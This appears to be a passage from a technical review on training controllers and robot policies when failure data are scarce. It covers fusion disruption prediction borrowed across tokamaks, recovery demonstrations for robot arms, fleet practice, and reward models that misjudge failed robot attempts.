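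Another approach is to test policies on a digital twin, a simulation that sensor data keep in step with the real plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used one to check policies before they acted on a real data centre's cooling system. The policies used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control without breaching the centre's service agreement. The twin combines physical equations with learned models, and the equations could in principle describe a pump failure that appears in no log. The learned models are less useful for such failures because, as the paper notes, they often generalise poorly beyond the conditions in their data.

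Evidence from real plants remains limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments, and that learned controllers have performed worse in operation as conditions changed. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that its field has done little work on using historical data to assess policies before deployment. Even good assessment methods would face the problem that Gottesman and colleagues found in hospitals, since engineers can use a log to evaluate a policy only on actions that someone took. To learn about failures, they need a simulator, a test rig they are willing to overheat, or records from another machine that has already failed.

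## Fusion reactors: learning from another machine's failures

Most industrial plants rely on fixed limits and fallback controllers to guard against failures missing from their logs. Fusion researchers have recorded thousands of failures, but on machines other than the one they most need to protect. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses strong magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for fusion. In a *disruption*, this confinement suddenly breaks down. The reaction stops and the plasma releases its energy into the vessel, where the heat and electromagnetic forces can damage the machine beyond repair.

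Existing tokamaks can usually survive a disruption, and researchers accept disruptions when exploring the machines' limits. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, trained predictors on 16,925 experimental runs, or *shots*, from three machines, and 3,725 of those shots ended in a disruption. ITER, a much larger reactor under construction in France, must keep its disruption rate at full power below 1%, according to Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*. ITER's own log must therefore contain very few examples of disruptions, the events its operators most need to predict.

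A prediction is useful even if it comes too late to save the shot. With about 30 milliseconds' warning, ITER could inject gas or shattered frozen pellets into the plasma, which ends the shot but greatly reduces the damage.

### From DIII-D to JET

In *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019) trained a neural network on shots from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and tested it on JET, a larger one in England. Every millisecond, the network receives measurements such as the plasma current and radiated power, and profiles of temperature and density from the plasma's core to its edge. One part of the network condenses the profiles, and another carries forward information from earlier in the shot. The network outputs a disruption risk score, and an alarm goes off if the score crosses a threshold.

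The training labels count every moment within a set time before a disruption as dangerous, and on JET about ten seconds worked best. This avoids the problem with moment-by-moment collision labels for cars, but it requires records that continue to the disruption. In JET's later shots, the mitigation system often stopped the plasma long before a disruption could occur, so nobody can know how those shots would have ended, just as nobody can know what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over.

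The table shows the AUC on JET, counting only alarms at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Best older method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DIII-D only | 0.616 | 0.836 |
| DIII-D and 21 JET shots | 0.851 | 0.911 |
| JET only | 0.893 | 0.952 |

Adding 21 JET shots, only five of them disruptive, to the training data closed about two thirds of the performance gap between the network and one trained on JET's own log. The improvement levelled off after about seven disruptive shots. But the other 16 added shots were ordinary, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network needed examples of JET's failures or just a sample of how JET normally behaves.

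### Which shots to borrow

Zhu and colleagues separated these two effects. They used data from DIII-D, Alcator C-Mod in Massachusetts and EAST in China, and treated each in turn as the new machine. Their network takes 12 measurements over ten consecutive time steps and must predict a disruption 50 milliseconds ahead. Because a state that is dangerous on one machine may be less so on another, they also softened the labels on shots from the other machines, treating "disruptive" as slightly less than certain.

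| New machine | Other two machines only | With 10 disruptive and 10 ordinary shots added | New machine's full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.973 |
| DIII-D | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| C-Mod | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.801 |

The researchers then tried twelve mixtures of data with EAST as the new machine. The best mixture with few EAST disruptions contained 20 of them, all 5,995 ordinary EAST shots and all 1,424 disruptive shots from the other two machines. It scored 0.959, close to the 0.973 achieved with EAST's full log and its 2,301 disruptions. The score fell when they removed the 20 EAST disruptions, half of the ordinary EAST shots or the disruptive shots from the other machines. It also fell when they added 7,205 ordinary shots from the other machines.

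Zhu and colleagues tested whether borrowed disruptions helped only by correcting a shortage of disruptive examples. They cut the ordinary EAST shots until disruptive shots outnumbered them. Borrowed disruptions still helped, and borrowed ordinary shots still did harm. Both effects also appeared when DIII-D or C-Mod was the new machine.

Some researchers have concluded that data from normal operation are specific to each machine, while data from disruptions contain knowledge that applies to other machines. Tokamaks differ in size, wall material and normal operating range, so a healthy plasma in one can look abnormal by the standards of another. Plasmas in different tokamaks behave more alike shortly before a disruption. For example, the voltage around the plasma ring tends to rise on several machines.

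A log without disruptions is therefore still useful, because a predictor for ITER could learn normal operation from ITER's ordinary shots and the signs of danger from other machines' disruptions. But the best training mixture still included 20 disruptions from the new machine. If fewer than 1% of ITER's full-power shots end in disruption, collecting that many would take more than 2,000 shots.

### Predicting the first disruption

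*Disruption prediction for future tokamak reactors from different perspectives* (Zheng, Ai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that can operate from a new machine's first shot. The detector compresses the measurements and then tries to reconstruct them. It is trained to reconstruct ordinary shots accurately and, where examples are available, the moments before a disruption poorly. A large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Like a pessimistic policy, the detector treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, so it can also stop a healthy plasma that merely looks new.

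The researchers trained the detector on J-TEXT, a medium-sized Chinese tokamak, then ran it on EAST's shots in order, retraining it regularly. It caught 85.9% of disruptions, with false alarms on 6.2% of ordinary shots. If 50 out of 1,000 shots were heading for a disruption, a detector with these rates would miss about 7 and needlessly stop about 59 others. The detector can also learn from a new machine's disruptions as they occur, and EAST has many more of them than ITER can tolerate.

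Zheng and colleagues also tested when shots from another machine help a conventional predictor, one penalized in training for contradicting known physical limits, such as the maximum density of a stable plasma. Trained on one disruptive and one ordinary shot from EAST, the predictor scored 0.836, and adding 1,021 J-TEXT shots lowered the score to 0.803. With ten EAST shots of each kind, the same addition raised the score from 0.890 to 0.945. The researchers think that two shots are too few to match one machine's data to the other's, so adding the J-TEXT shots can make the network less accurate. A result based on two shots may also depend heavily on which two were used.

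Liu and colleagues wanted a predictor trained on EAST to work on J-TEXT, so they tried to replace the missing J-TEXT disruptions with simulated ones. They simulated J-TEXT plasmas from physical equations, caused disruptions by adding impurities, and calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have measured. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, so they took readings at 12 positions around the ring to get 12 training samples from each one. They also gave the simulated signals the average frequency content of EAST's measurements to make them resemble real ones.

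| Training data | Disruptions caught | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With unadjusted simulations | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adjusted simulations | 69% | 45% | 57% |

The paper presents the rise from 50% to 57% as an improvement, but the predictor also caught fewer disruptions. The gap between its catch rate and its false alarm rate barely changed, from 23 to 24 percentage points, so raising the alarm threshold might have done about as much. Of the 1,596 test shots, 1,300 were ordinary, so a predictor that never gave an alarm would have been right 81% of the time. These simulations cannot yet replace real failures, although Liu and colleagues expect larger and more varied sets to work better.

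Better measurements may help more. Shen's workshop summary, *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided methods*, reports a predictor that caught about 90% of EAST's disruptions without training on any EAST shots, but gave false alarms on about 30% of ordinary shots. It used high-quality data and measurements normalised to make different machines comparable.

### When another machine's failures are informative

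These results suggest that borrowing data from another machine works when both machines fail through the same physical process and their sensors show it similarly and early enough to act. About 40% of C-Mod's disruptive sequences looked much like ordinary operation, mainly because molybdenum from its metal wall can cool the plasma within a few tens of milliseconds, which leaves little warning. Even training on C-Mod's own full log gave a score of only 0.801, and data from slower disruptions on other machines can't add a warning that C-Mod's sensors don't record.

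Engineers also have to adjust the time scale from one machine to another. Zhu and colleagues treated the last 75 milliseconds before a disruption as the unstable phase on C-Mod, the last 400 on DIII-D and the last 500 on EAST. For a new machine, engineers would have to estimate the length of this phase from physics or from the machine's first few disruptions.

ITER may also fail in ways that no existing log records. Liu and colleagues point to heating by alpha particles, which the fusion reaction itself produces, and to different patterns of impurity build-up. A predictor trained on older machines might recognise the late stages of such a disruption if they resemble familiar ones, but it has no basis for recognising a new cause early.

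Operators of a new machine might collect some failure data with less damage by first running it at low power or low current. Zheng and colleagues tested this idea by training predictors mostly on shots at lower currents, with only ten from the highest range. They scored the results by AUC and by a "disruption budget", which gives more weight to disruptions that are likely to do more damage. The disruptions missed by a predictor with an AUC of 0.97 used up 3.5% of the test budget, compared with 2.3% for a predictor with an AUC of 0.94. AUC can therefore favour the wrong predictor, because it gives mild and severe disruptions equal weight.

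### Steering away from an instability

In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard, Princeton scientists make AI breakthrough for fusion energy* (2019), Kates-Harbeck calls mitigation "a rather crude approach" and says the next goal is to control the plasma to avoid disruptions. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues did this on DIII-D for tearing instability, the leading cause of disruptions. In this instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which lets energy escape from the plasma. Raising the pressure produces more fusion but eventually triggers the instability, and under some conditions lowering the pressure can trigger it too.

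The researchers first trained a network on past DIII-D shots, labelled by whether tearing had occurred. From the state of the plasma and the planned control settings, it predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as a simulator in which to train a policy. At each training step, the program picked a recorded plasma state, the policy chose the heating power and the shape of the plasma, and the simulator predicted the result. The reward was

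R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

Here β is the normalised pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k is the highest likelihood the designers would tolerate. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 when T is 0.49 but −0.01 when T is 0.51. Most of the penalty for crossing the threshold comes from losing the reward for pressure. Starting each step from a recorded state also limits the build-up of simulator errors, which had spoiled PROCO's longer simulations.

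The real test was one experimental session under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, in which tearing is especially likely to end in a disruption. Before the policy took over, every shot in the session except a low-pressure one had disrupted. In one of them, a conventional controller held the pressure at 2.3 until tearing began after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. Seo and colleagues describe four shots under learned control:

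| Shot | Result |
|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | Disrupted after a sudden instability at 5.5 seconds |
| k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| Extra radio-frequency heating | Disrupted after an unrelated loss of current control |

The most cautious policy failed because it could not reduce the heating below a minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma from losing its good confinement. The simulator's predictions, recalculated afterwards, showed the danger 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to reduce the heating, but the heating was already at this minimum. The policy had trained without the minimum, so it had not learned to avoid states in which it would need to go lower. By the time of the warning, the plasma may already have been in an infeasible state for this controller.

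The session shows that a policy trained on recorded failures can steer a real plasma, but it included far too few shots to establish a disruption rate. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 consecutive shots without a disruption to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Seo and colleagues also tested the policy on 1,000 recorded plasma states, and it reduced the likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of the unstable ones. That figure comes from the simulator in which the policy trained, so it mainly shows that training worked as intended.

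The session's conditions also lay within the range of the training data, which included many instabilities on the same machine. Moving such a policy to ITER would be harder than moving an alarm, because the policy also depends on how the new plasma responds to each control. Seo and colleagues note that ITER's sensors and controls will differ from DIII-D's and that policies for more limited equipment still have to be developed.

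Later work on DIII-D adds protection around the learned parts. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a network predicts tearing and simple rules decide how to respond. When the predicted probability passes 10%, one microwave source turns towards the layer of plasma where tearing starts, and at 20% a second one does too. Fixed limits apply to every command. If a sensor that a controller needs fails, or two controllers give conflicting orders, the system sends no new command. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a future version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead.

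## Teleoperated robots that were never shown how to recover

A robot arm fails far more often than a fusion reactor, and its failures usually do little damage. Yet the recordings that engineers use to train robot arms mostly show successes. A person makes these recordings by *teleoperation*, guiding the arm by remote control, and engineers normally set aside the failed attempts before training a policy to imitate the rest. The policy is therefore trained on thousands of examples of picking things up, but few or none that show a dropped object or what to do next.

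*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public set of such recordings. Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions steered identical arms with virtual-reality hand controllers. Software picked each task at random from a list the operator had entered, and the operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The set contains about 76,000 successes, or 350 hours. The researchers also published about 16,000 failures, roughly one in six of all attempts, but don't count them towards the size of the set.

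People who train policies on DROID can therefore use the failures, but often don't. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a training set of 74,604 successful DROID recordings, with long pauses cut out. An attempt can still count as a success if the operator misses a grasp and tries again, so such a set may contain some small recoveries.

### Failures that the robots caused themselves

Most recent policies of this kind are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, the best models succeed almost every time, but each test starts from a tidy scene.

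In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what models do after something has gone wrong. They ran six models on 130 LIBERO tasks and collected 2,178 states in which a model had failed but a robot could still complete the task. A vision-language model found the moment of failure in each video and judged how hard the failure would be to put right, and four experienced robot operators checked its judgements.

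The table shows the four levels of difficulty and how often one model, OpenVLA-OFT, recovered. The ranges cover four groups of tasks.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action retry | Repeat the action, for example after a missed grasp | 39–57% |
| Action adaptation | Grasp or approach the object differently | 12–42% |
| Object state recovery | Restore the object first, for example by moving a displaced bowl back | 9–25% |
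| Environmental recovery | Clear away something else that blocks the task | 0–9% |

In one group of tasks, the robot has to pick out a bowl by its position. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of them from a normal start but only 15.6% from the failure states. Seven of its sixteen published recovery rates by level are identical to those of another model, π0, so some may be copying errors. But no model did well at environmental recovery. The highest rate in any group was 12.4%, and all six models scored zero in the group with the most tasks.

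The test is harder than recovering from everyday slips. A state counts as a failure only if the model's current course would not have completed the task, which excludes slips the model corrected by itself. Half the runs also started with the gripper fully closed, regardless of its position in the original failure.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

In one recorded run, the robot misses a black bowl, then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, a carton of orange juice has fallen on its side and the robot keeps trying to grasp it as if it were upright. A policy that copies successful recordings can easily learn to move to the plate whether or not it is holding the bowl, because in those recordings the bowl is nearly always in the gripper when the arm starts toward the plate.

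Real robots make the same mistake. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them in 320 runs on a cheap robot arm. In 98% of its failed runs, ACT, a policy without large-scale pretraining, continued with actions that did not fit the actual scene, such as trying to move an object it had not grasped. The figure for π0.5, the most successful of the four, was 46%. After a failure, π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 cases and ACT in 2 of 31.

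Part of the problem is action chunking. It can reduce compounding error, but the policy doesn't respond to new images until it has finished its current sequence of actions. The simulated robots perform 20 actions per second, so a sequence of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds. If a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second loses its object at the start of the sequence, it travels another 32 centimetres before the policy can react.

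When Liu and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 4 actions to 32, recovery rates fell in all four groups of tasks. But their main tests used sequences of only 8 actions, or 0.4 seconds, which is too short to explain why a robot would move an empty gripper all the way to a plate. Looking more often doesn't help if the policy hasn't learned to respond to an empty gripper.

### Three thousand recoveries, a small gain

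The obvious remedy is to train on *recovery demonstrations*, recordings in which a person starts from a failed or disturbed state and corrects it so that the task can continue. Four people made 3,184 of these from 413 of the simulated failure states, which the researchers left out of the test. The researchers then retrained two of the models on the ordinary demonstrations plus the recoveries, which made up 40% of the images.

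On the tasks with the bowl, OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose only from 15.6% to 17.8%. The average of its published rates for the four groups rose from 23.0% before this training to 25.4% after it. For the other model, GR00T N1.5, the average rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. Even after training on recoveries, one model reached straight for a wine bottle when a bowl was in the way, and pushed the bowl around instead of moving it aside first.

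These results don't show that recovery demonstrations are useless. The retraining was short, equivalent to about half a pass through the images. The 413 failure states were also spread across 110 kinds of task, an average of fewer than four each, and a fallen carton can end up in many more positions than that.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that recovery training transfers poorly to ordinary tasks, because success from a normal start barely changed, going from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T. But there was little to gain, and the GR00T figures are compatible with full transfer of a small improvement in recovery. GR00T failed in 13.5% of ordinary runs, and its recovery rate had risen by 3.4 percentage points. If that improvement carried over completely, it would rescue about 3.4% of the failed runs and raise the success rate by about 0.5 points. The actual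 rise was 0.7 points.

### A hundred household tasks

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot does housework. The organisers supplied 20,000 teleoperated demonstrations, about 1,950 hours, which also contained almost no recoveries. A single failed grasp ended many of the policy's runs.

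The team first tried scripted recoveries. Language-model agents wrote short programs of steps such as approach, grasp and release. Each program started from a state that the policy had reached in a failed run. Training on the resulting recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On a picture-hanging task, the training fixed the targeted mistake, but the robot still didn't complete the whole task. Writing and checking the programs took too long to repeat for 100 tasks.

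The team then collected human corrections for setting up a coffee station. They trained one copy of the policy on the task's 200 demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus 70 corrections, which totaled about nine minutes of recording. The average score, which gives partial credit for an unfinished task, was 0.367 with the corrections and 0.267 without. If the corrections had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 13% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant.

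Larchenko and colleagues think both kinds of recovery data probably helped most while the policy was undertrained. They write that the policy closed most of the gap by itself as the main training run went on, but they did not test this in a controlled comparison. On the 50 tasks repeated from the 2025 challenge, the team's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, which they attribute to longer training, more varied demonstrations and a better model. Longer training didn't solve the whole problem, because the policy still scored only 0.392 over all 100 tasks and zero on eight of them.

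They also used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to rescue the policy during a run. Another model monitored the cameras and gave Astra control for up to 30 seconds at a time when the policy was stuck. The team could not attribute any gain to these rescues. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, all eight runs scored zero, because control went back after a rescue to a policy that still couldn't do the precise step.

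Astra did much better when it controlled the robot throughout. Before the test it practised each task in the simulator, where it could save the scene before a difficult step, fail, compare its attempt with a human demonstration and try again. It averaged 0.639 on 14 tasks, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, since the team chose tasks where Astra had already done better or the policy scored about zero. A typical run cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times longer than real time, with the simulation paused while the model ran.

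### Recoveries filmed by hand

Recovery demonstrations on a real robot are slow to make because someone has to create the failure, steer the arm through the correction and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sped this up by having people make the corrections with their own hands while a camera recorded what they saw. An operator produced about 517 recordings an hour this way, compared with 49 using the robot.

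A human hand doesn't move like a gripper, so the robot can't copy it directly. EgoRecovery uses the human movement only for a rough profile of how much correction remains over the next moments. The robot learns the direction of the correction and how to make contact with objects from its own data. A separate part of the network estimates whether the scene requires a recovery. If the estimate is no, the profile has almost no effect on the robot's actions.

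The researchers tested this on four tabletop tasks with a real robot, including stacking cubes and placing a brush in a cup. Each rate in the table comes from 80 runs.

| Training data besides 50 robot successes per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
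| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same recordings, with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Without recoveries in its training data, the policy never completed a task from a failed start, even with 300 more successes. Human recoveries helped a great deal, but only when the data also included some robot recoveries. The mixture also outperformed 80 robot recoveries alone, which took about as much operator time and gave a 60% success rate from a failed start.

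The gains are far larger than in LIBERO-Recover, probably because the training matched the test much more closely. Each task had 50 robot recoveries from the same range of failures as the test, rather than from a handful of states. Ge and colleagues say the method does not replace robot recordings when a failure requires an entirely new skill.

Recovery recordings also raised the success rate for normal starts from 37.5% to 56.3%. But each one continues into the ordinary task after the correction, so the policy also had more ordinary work to copy. A comparison with 100 robot successes would have separated the two effects.

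### An agent that looks for failures

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to look for failures in simulation before a real robot encounters them. The agent builds a simulated copy of the workstation from camera images and recorded movements, attempts the task there, and works out a correction whenever an attempt fails. Its successful attempts train one policy to do the task, and its corrections, with instructions such as "push the stuck ring down", train another to recover from failures.

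On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy, switches to the recovery policy when something goes wrong, and checks that the scene is ready for another attempt. If no known recovery works, a person demonstrates one, which becomes training data for the next round. This is a form of DAgger in which people help only when the robot is stuck, so one operator can supervise several robots.

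The team tested four tasks, such as packing a pencil box and stacking rings on a peg, with 20 runs each. The original task policy succeeded in 23.8% of runs. After further training on its own successes and on human demonstrations from the rounds of practice, it succeeded in 77.5%. Adding the recovery skills raised this to 87.5%. That last gain is eight more successes in 80 runs, which could be chance, although all four tasks improved.

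On one task, people had to take over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven runs, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 35%. Success improved mostly because the task policy failed less often, which supports the BEHAVIOR team's view that better ordinary performance removes much of the need for recoveries. However, the policy had improved by practising on the real robot and getting help where it was stuck, rather than by copying more of the original demonstrations.

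### Practice with real failures

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has made practice the main way its robots improve. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a policy folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso on real robots. A person marked each run as a success or a failure, and in some runs an operator took over to correct a mistake. A second network used these results to estimate how much each action had helped. The policy then trained on all the actions, including those from failed runs, each labelled good or bad according to that estimate. When the policy ran after training, it was always given the "good" label, so that it would not imitate the bad actions.

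On espresso and a varied laundry task, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Another test used no human corrections or new demonstrations. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 practice runs, it succeeded 97% of the time.

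The team does not think human corrections are enough on their own. Taking over disrupts the run, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve finer qualities such as speed. They are most useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. The system still needed people to judge the runs and reset the scenes.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this with a fleet of up to 96 robots that share one policy. After initial training on demonstrations and human corrections, the policy learns only from what the robots do. When a run fails, a program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. Training then uses those moments from the successful runs more often, and the policy never copies the failed actions.

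On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% (25 failures in 120 runs) to 98.3% (2 failures in 120). Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% on robots that had not collected any of the training data. People still marked each run and reset the scenes.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, a later Physical Intelligence model called π0.7 receives each recording together with information about it, so that lower-quality data improve the model instead of making it worse. Engineers who train such a model have less reason to discard failed attempts.

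### Must someone show the robot how to recover?

EgoRecovery's zero successes in 80 runs from a failed start are the best evidence that recovery data are essential. The T-shirt and phone results are consistent with this, even though people added no new recoveries there. A robot that sometimes recovers during practice creates the missing examples itself, and training makes such recoveries more common.

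This works only if the robot sometimes recovers. If 600 practice runs reach the same failure and the policy recovers 5% of the time, the runs will contain about 30 recoveries to learn from. If it recovers once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 55% chance that the runs will contain none. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little beyond what the policy already tends to do. A few human demonstrations are therefore likely to help most with failures like those at LIBERO-Recover's hardest level, where the models almost never recovered.

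A policy may also rarely encounter the worst situations when it practices. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes deliberately causing slips and displacing objects, then recording the corrections. This gives more examples of serious trouble than the policy's own runs, which are mostly routine or close to it. The paper treats the two sources as complementary.

It is harder to judge whether scale alone would be enough. The six models in *LIBERO-Recover* apparently started from networks trained on general images and text, then learned robot control from only 6,193 demonstrations. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how models trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot data would perform. On the cheap arm, π0.5 recovered more often than the other policies without any added recovery demonstrations, but it still failed to recover in 18 of 26 cases.

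Practice and recovery demonstrations also depend on failures being reversible. In most of these tests, a robot that drops a plastic cup, picks it up and finishes the task scores the same as one that never drops it. In the espresso task, however, dropping the coffee holder or spilling coffee counts as a failure. A policy trained to recover from dropping plastic cups might be no more careful with a real glass, which would break the first time it was dropped.

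## Judging robot behaviour after seeing mostly successes

Practice made Physical Intelligence's robots far more reliable, but people still had to mark each run as a success or a failure. Software that recognises failure could do this marking and also stop a run that is going wrong. It comes in three main forms. A *reward model* scores how well a recorded behaviour did its task. A *critic* estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to success, so it can steer a policy while the robot moves. A *failure detector* monitors a run and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Engineers train all three on robot recordings, most of which show successes.

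### Scores that rise while the robot fails

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three reward models with human judgement. Their recordings came from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites give different policies the same instruction, let each one try it on a robot arm, and score the attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether each reward model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators had.

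The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and turning objects, and to 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. Only 47 of the 723 tasks involved tools. If each had supplied one pair, the margin of error on a 62% result would be about 14 points, so the decline across several kinds of task is better evidence than the tool figures alone.

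In one test, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another recording, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was supposed to pour them onto, and two of the three scores still rose.

The training of one of these models, ReWiND, suggests how this can happen. It learned from successful demonstrations by minimising

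Σ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²],

where rₜ is its score at frame t of a success lasting T frames, and rₜ⁻ is its score for an altered copy that stands in for a failure. The correct score is therefore 0.5 halfway through a success and 1 at the end. A model that ignored the robot and tracked only the elapsed time would fit all the successes perfectly. Whatever ReWiND learns about failure has to come from the altered copies.

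Altered copies of successful recordings, made for example by running part of a video backwards, are poor substitutes for recordings of failures. A reversed recording of a successful lift shows the lid returning to where it started without touching the bowl. This can teach the model that undoing the task is bad, but every image in it also occurs in a successful recording, so none shows a collision, a spill or a slipping grasp. Tian and colleagues add that altered successes can't faithfully reproduce the failures that occur when a policy controls the robot.

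The other two models have different weaknesses. GVL uses a general vision-language model, GPT-5, whose training data contained few relevant robot failures. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on estimates of progress, which are higher when a robot is getting closer to its goal, even if it moves roughly.

### Adding real failures

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining. Written descriptions, such as the robot grasping the right object but failing to release it, brought little or no improvement. Descriptions together with video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures were obvious, such as a completely missed grasp. This combination was not enough for tasks that involved using tools.

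For the harder tasks, the prompt also had to include scores. The researchers had GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human ranking. They then added the worse attempt and its frame-by-frame scores to the prompt. This improved accuracy by about 10%, even for tool use and pouring. With the new prompt, GVL's score in one recording fell sharply when the robot dropped a wiper.

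The gains from the videos suggest that seeing plenty of accidents in internet training data isn't enough. But the examples came from the same tasks as the tests, so the gains don't show that a model can apply what it learns from failures in one task to another. Another proposal is to write the criteria as explicit rules, as PROCO did for simulated robots, but Tian and colleagues reply that such rules have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

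### Failures made by changing the instruction

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing the instruction instead of reversing the video. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. They trained their reward model, also called RoboReward, on about 45,000 examples scored from 1 to 5, including about 7,300 RoboArena attempts with real successes and failures.

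Adding invented failures to the training data for the smaller of its two versions reduced the average error over the whole test from 1.45 points to 0.85. On the RoboArena attempts alone, the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. A large gain on the rest of the test isn't surprising, because that part contains many failures invented in the same way, and without such examples all the training recordings from outside RoboArena had the top score. Both sets of training data also included real failures, so the RoboArena result doesn't show that invented ones are useless.

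Changing the instruction attached to a recording can also produce wrong labels, because an action such as picking up a cup is the right start for many instructions. *CounterAlign* (2026) therefore treats relabelled recordings as a mixture of right and wrong behaviour instead of counting them all as failures.

*I-FailSense* (2025) also provides evidence for this approach. It describes a detector trained only on mismatches between instruction and behaviour. The detector correctly classified 89% of a set of simulated runs, although about 85% of the failures in that set were control errors rather than mismatches. Vision-language models without such training performed at about chance level or worse.

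Wrong scores do more harm when a policy trains on them. Lee and colleagues had a robot practise two tasks with rewards from different sources, then measured its success over 20 trials.

| Source of rewards | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave one attempt the top score although the gripper failed to grasp the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Its description of the same video included fingers closing around the handle. A policy rewarded for such attempts will tend to repeat them.

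### Comparing good attempts with bad ones

Real failures are hard to score frame by frame because progress may rise and fall several times. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by also training a reward model on comparisons. The model predicts which of two recordings shows the task done better, so a failure can be compared with a success instead of being scored itself. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

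The table shows how well different versions ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing scores 0 on average.

| Training | Simulated tasks | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress during successes | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.74 | 0.54 |
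| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On the new scenes, most of the improvement came before the model was trained on any recorded failures. Until then, its comparisons used reversed videos and recordings of other tasks, so these substitutes for failures have some value. Adding recorded failures improved the ranking further in both tests, but it also enlarged the training set, which more than doubled in the simulated test, from 1,709 recordings to 3,638.

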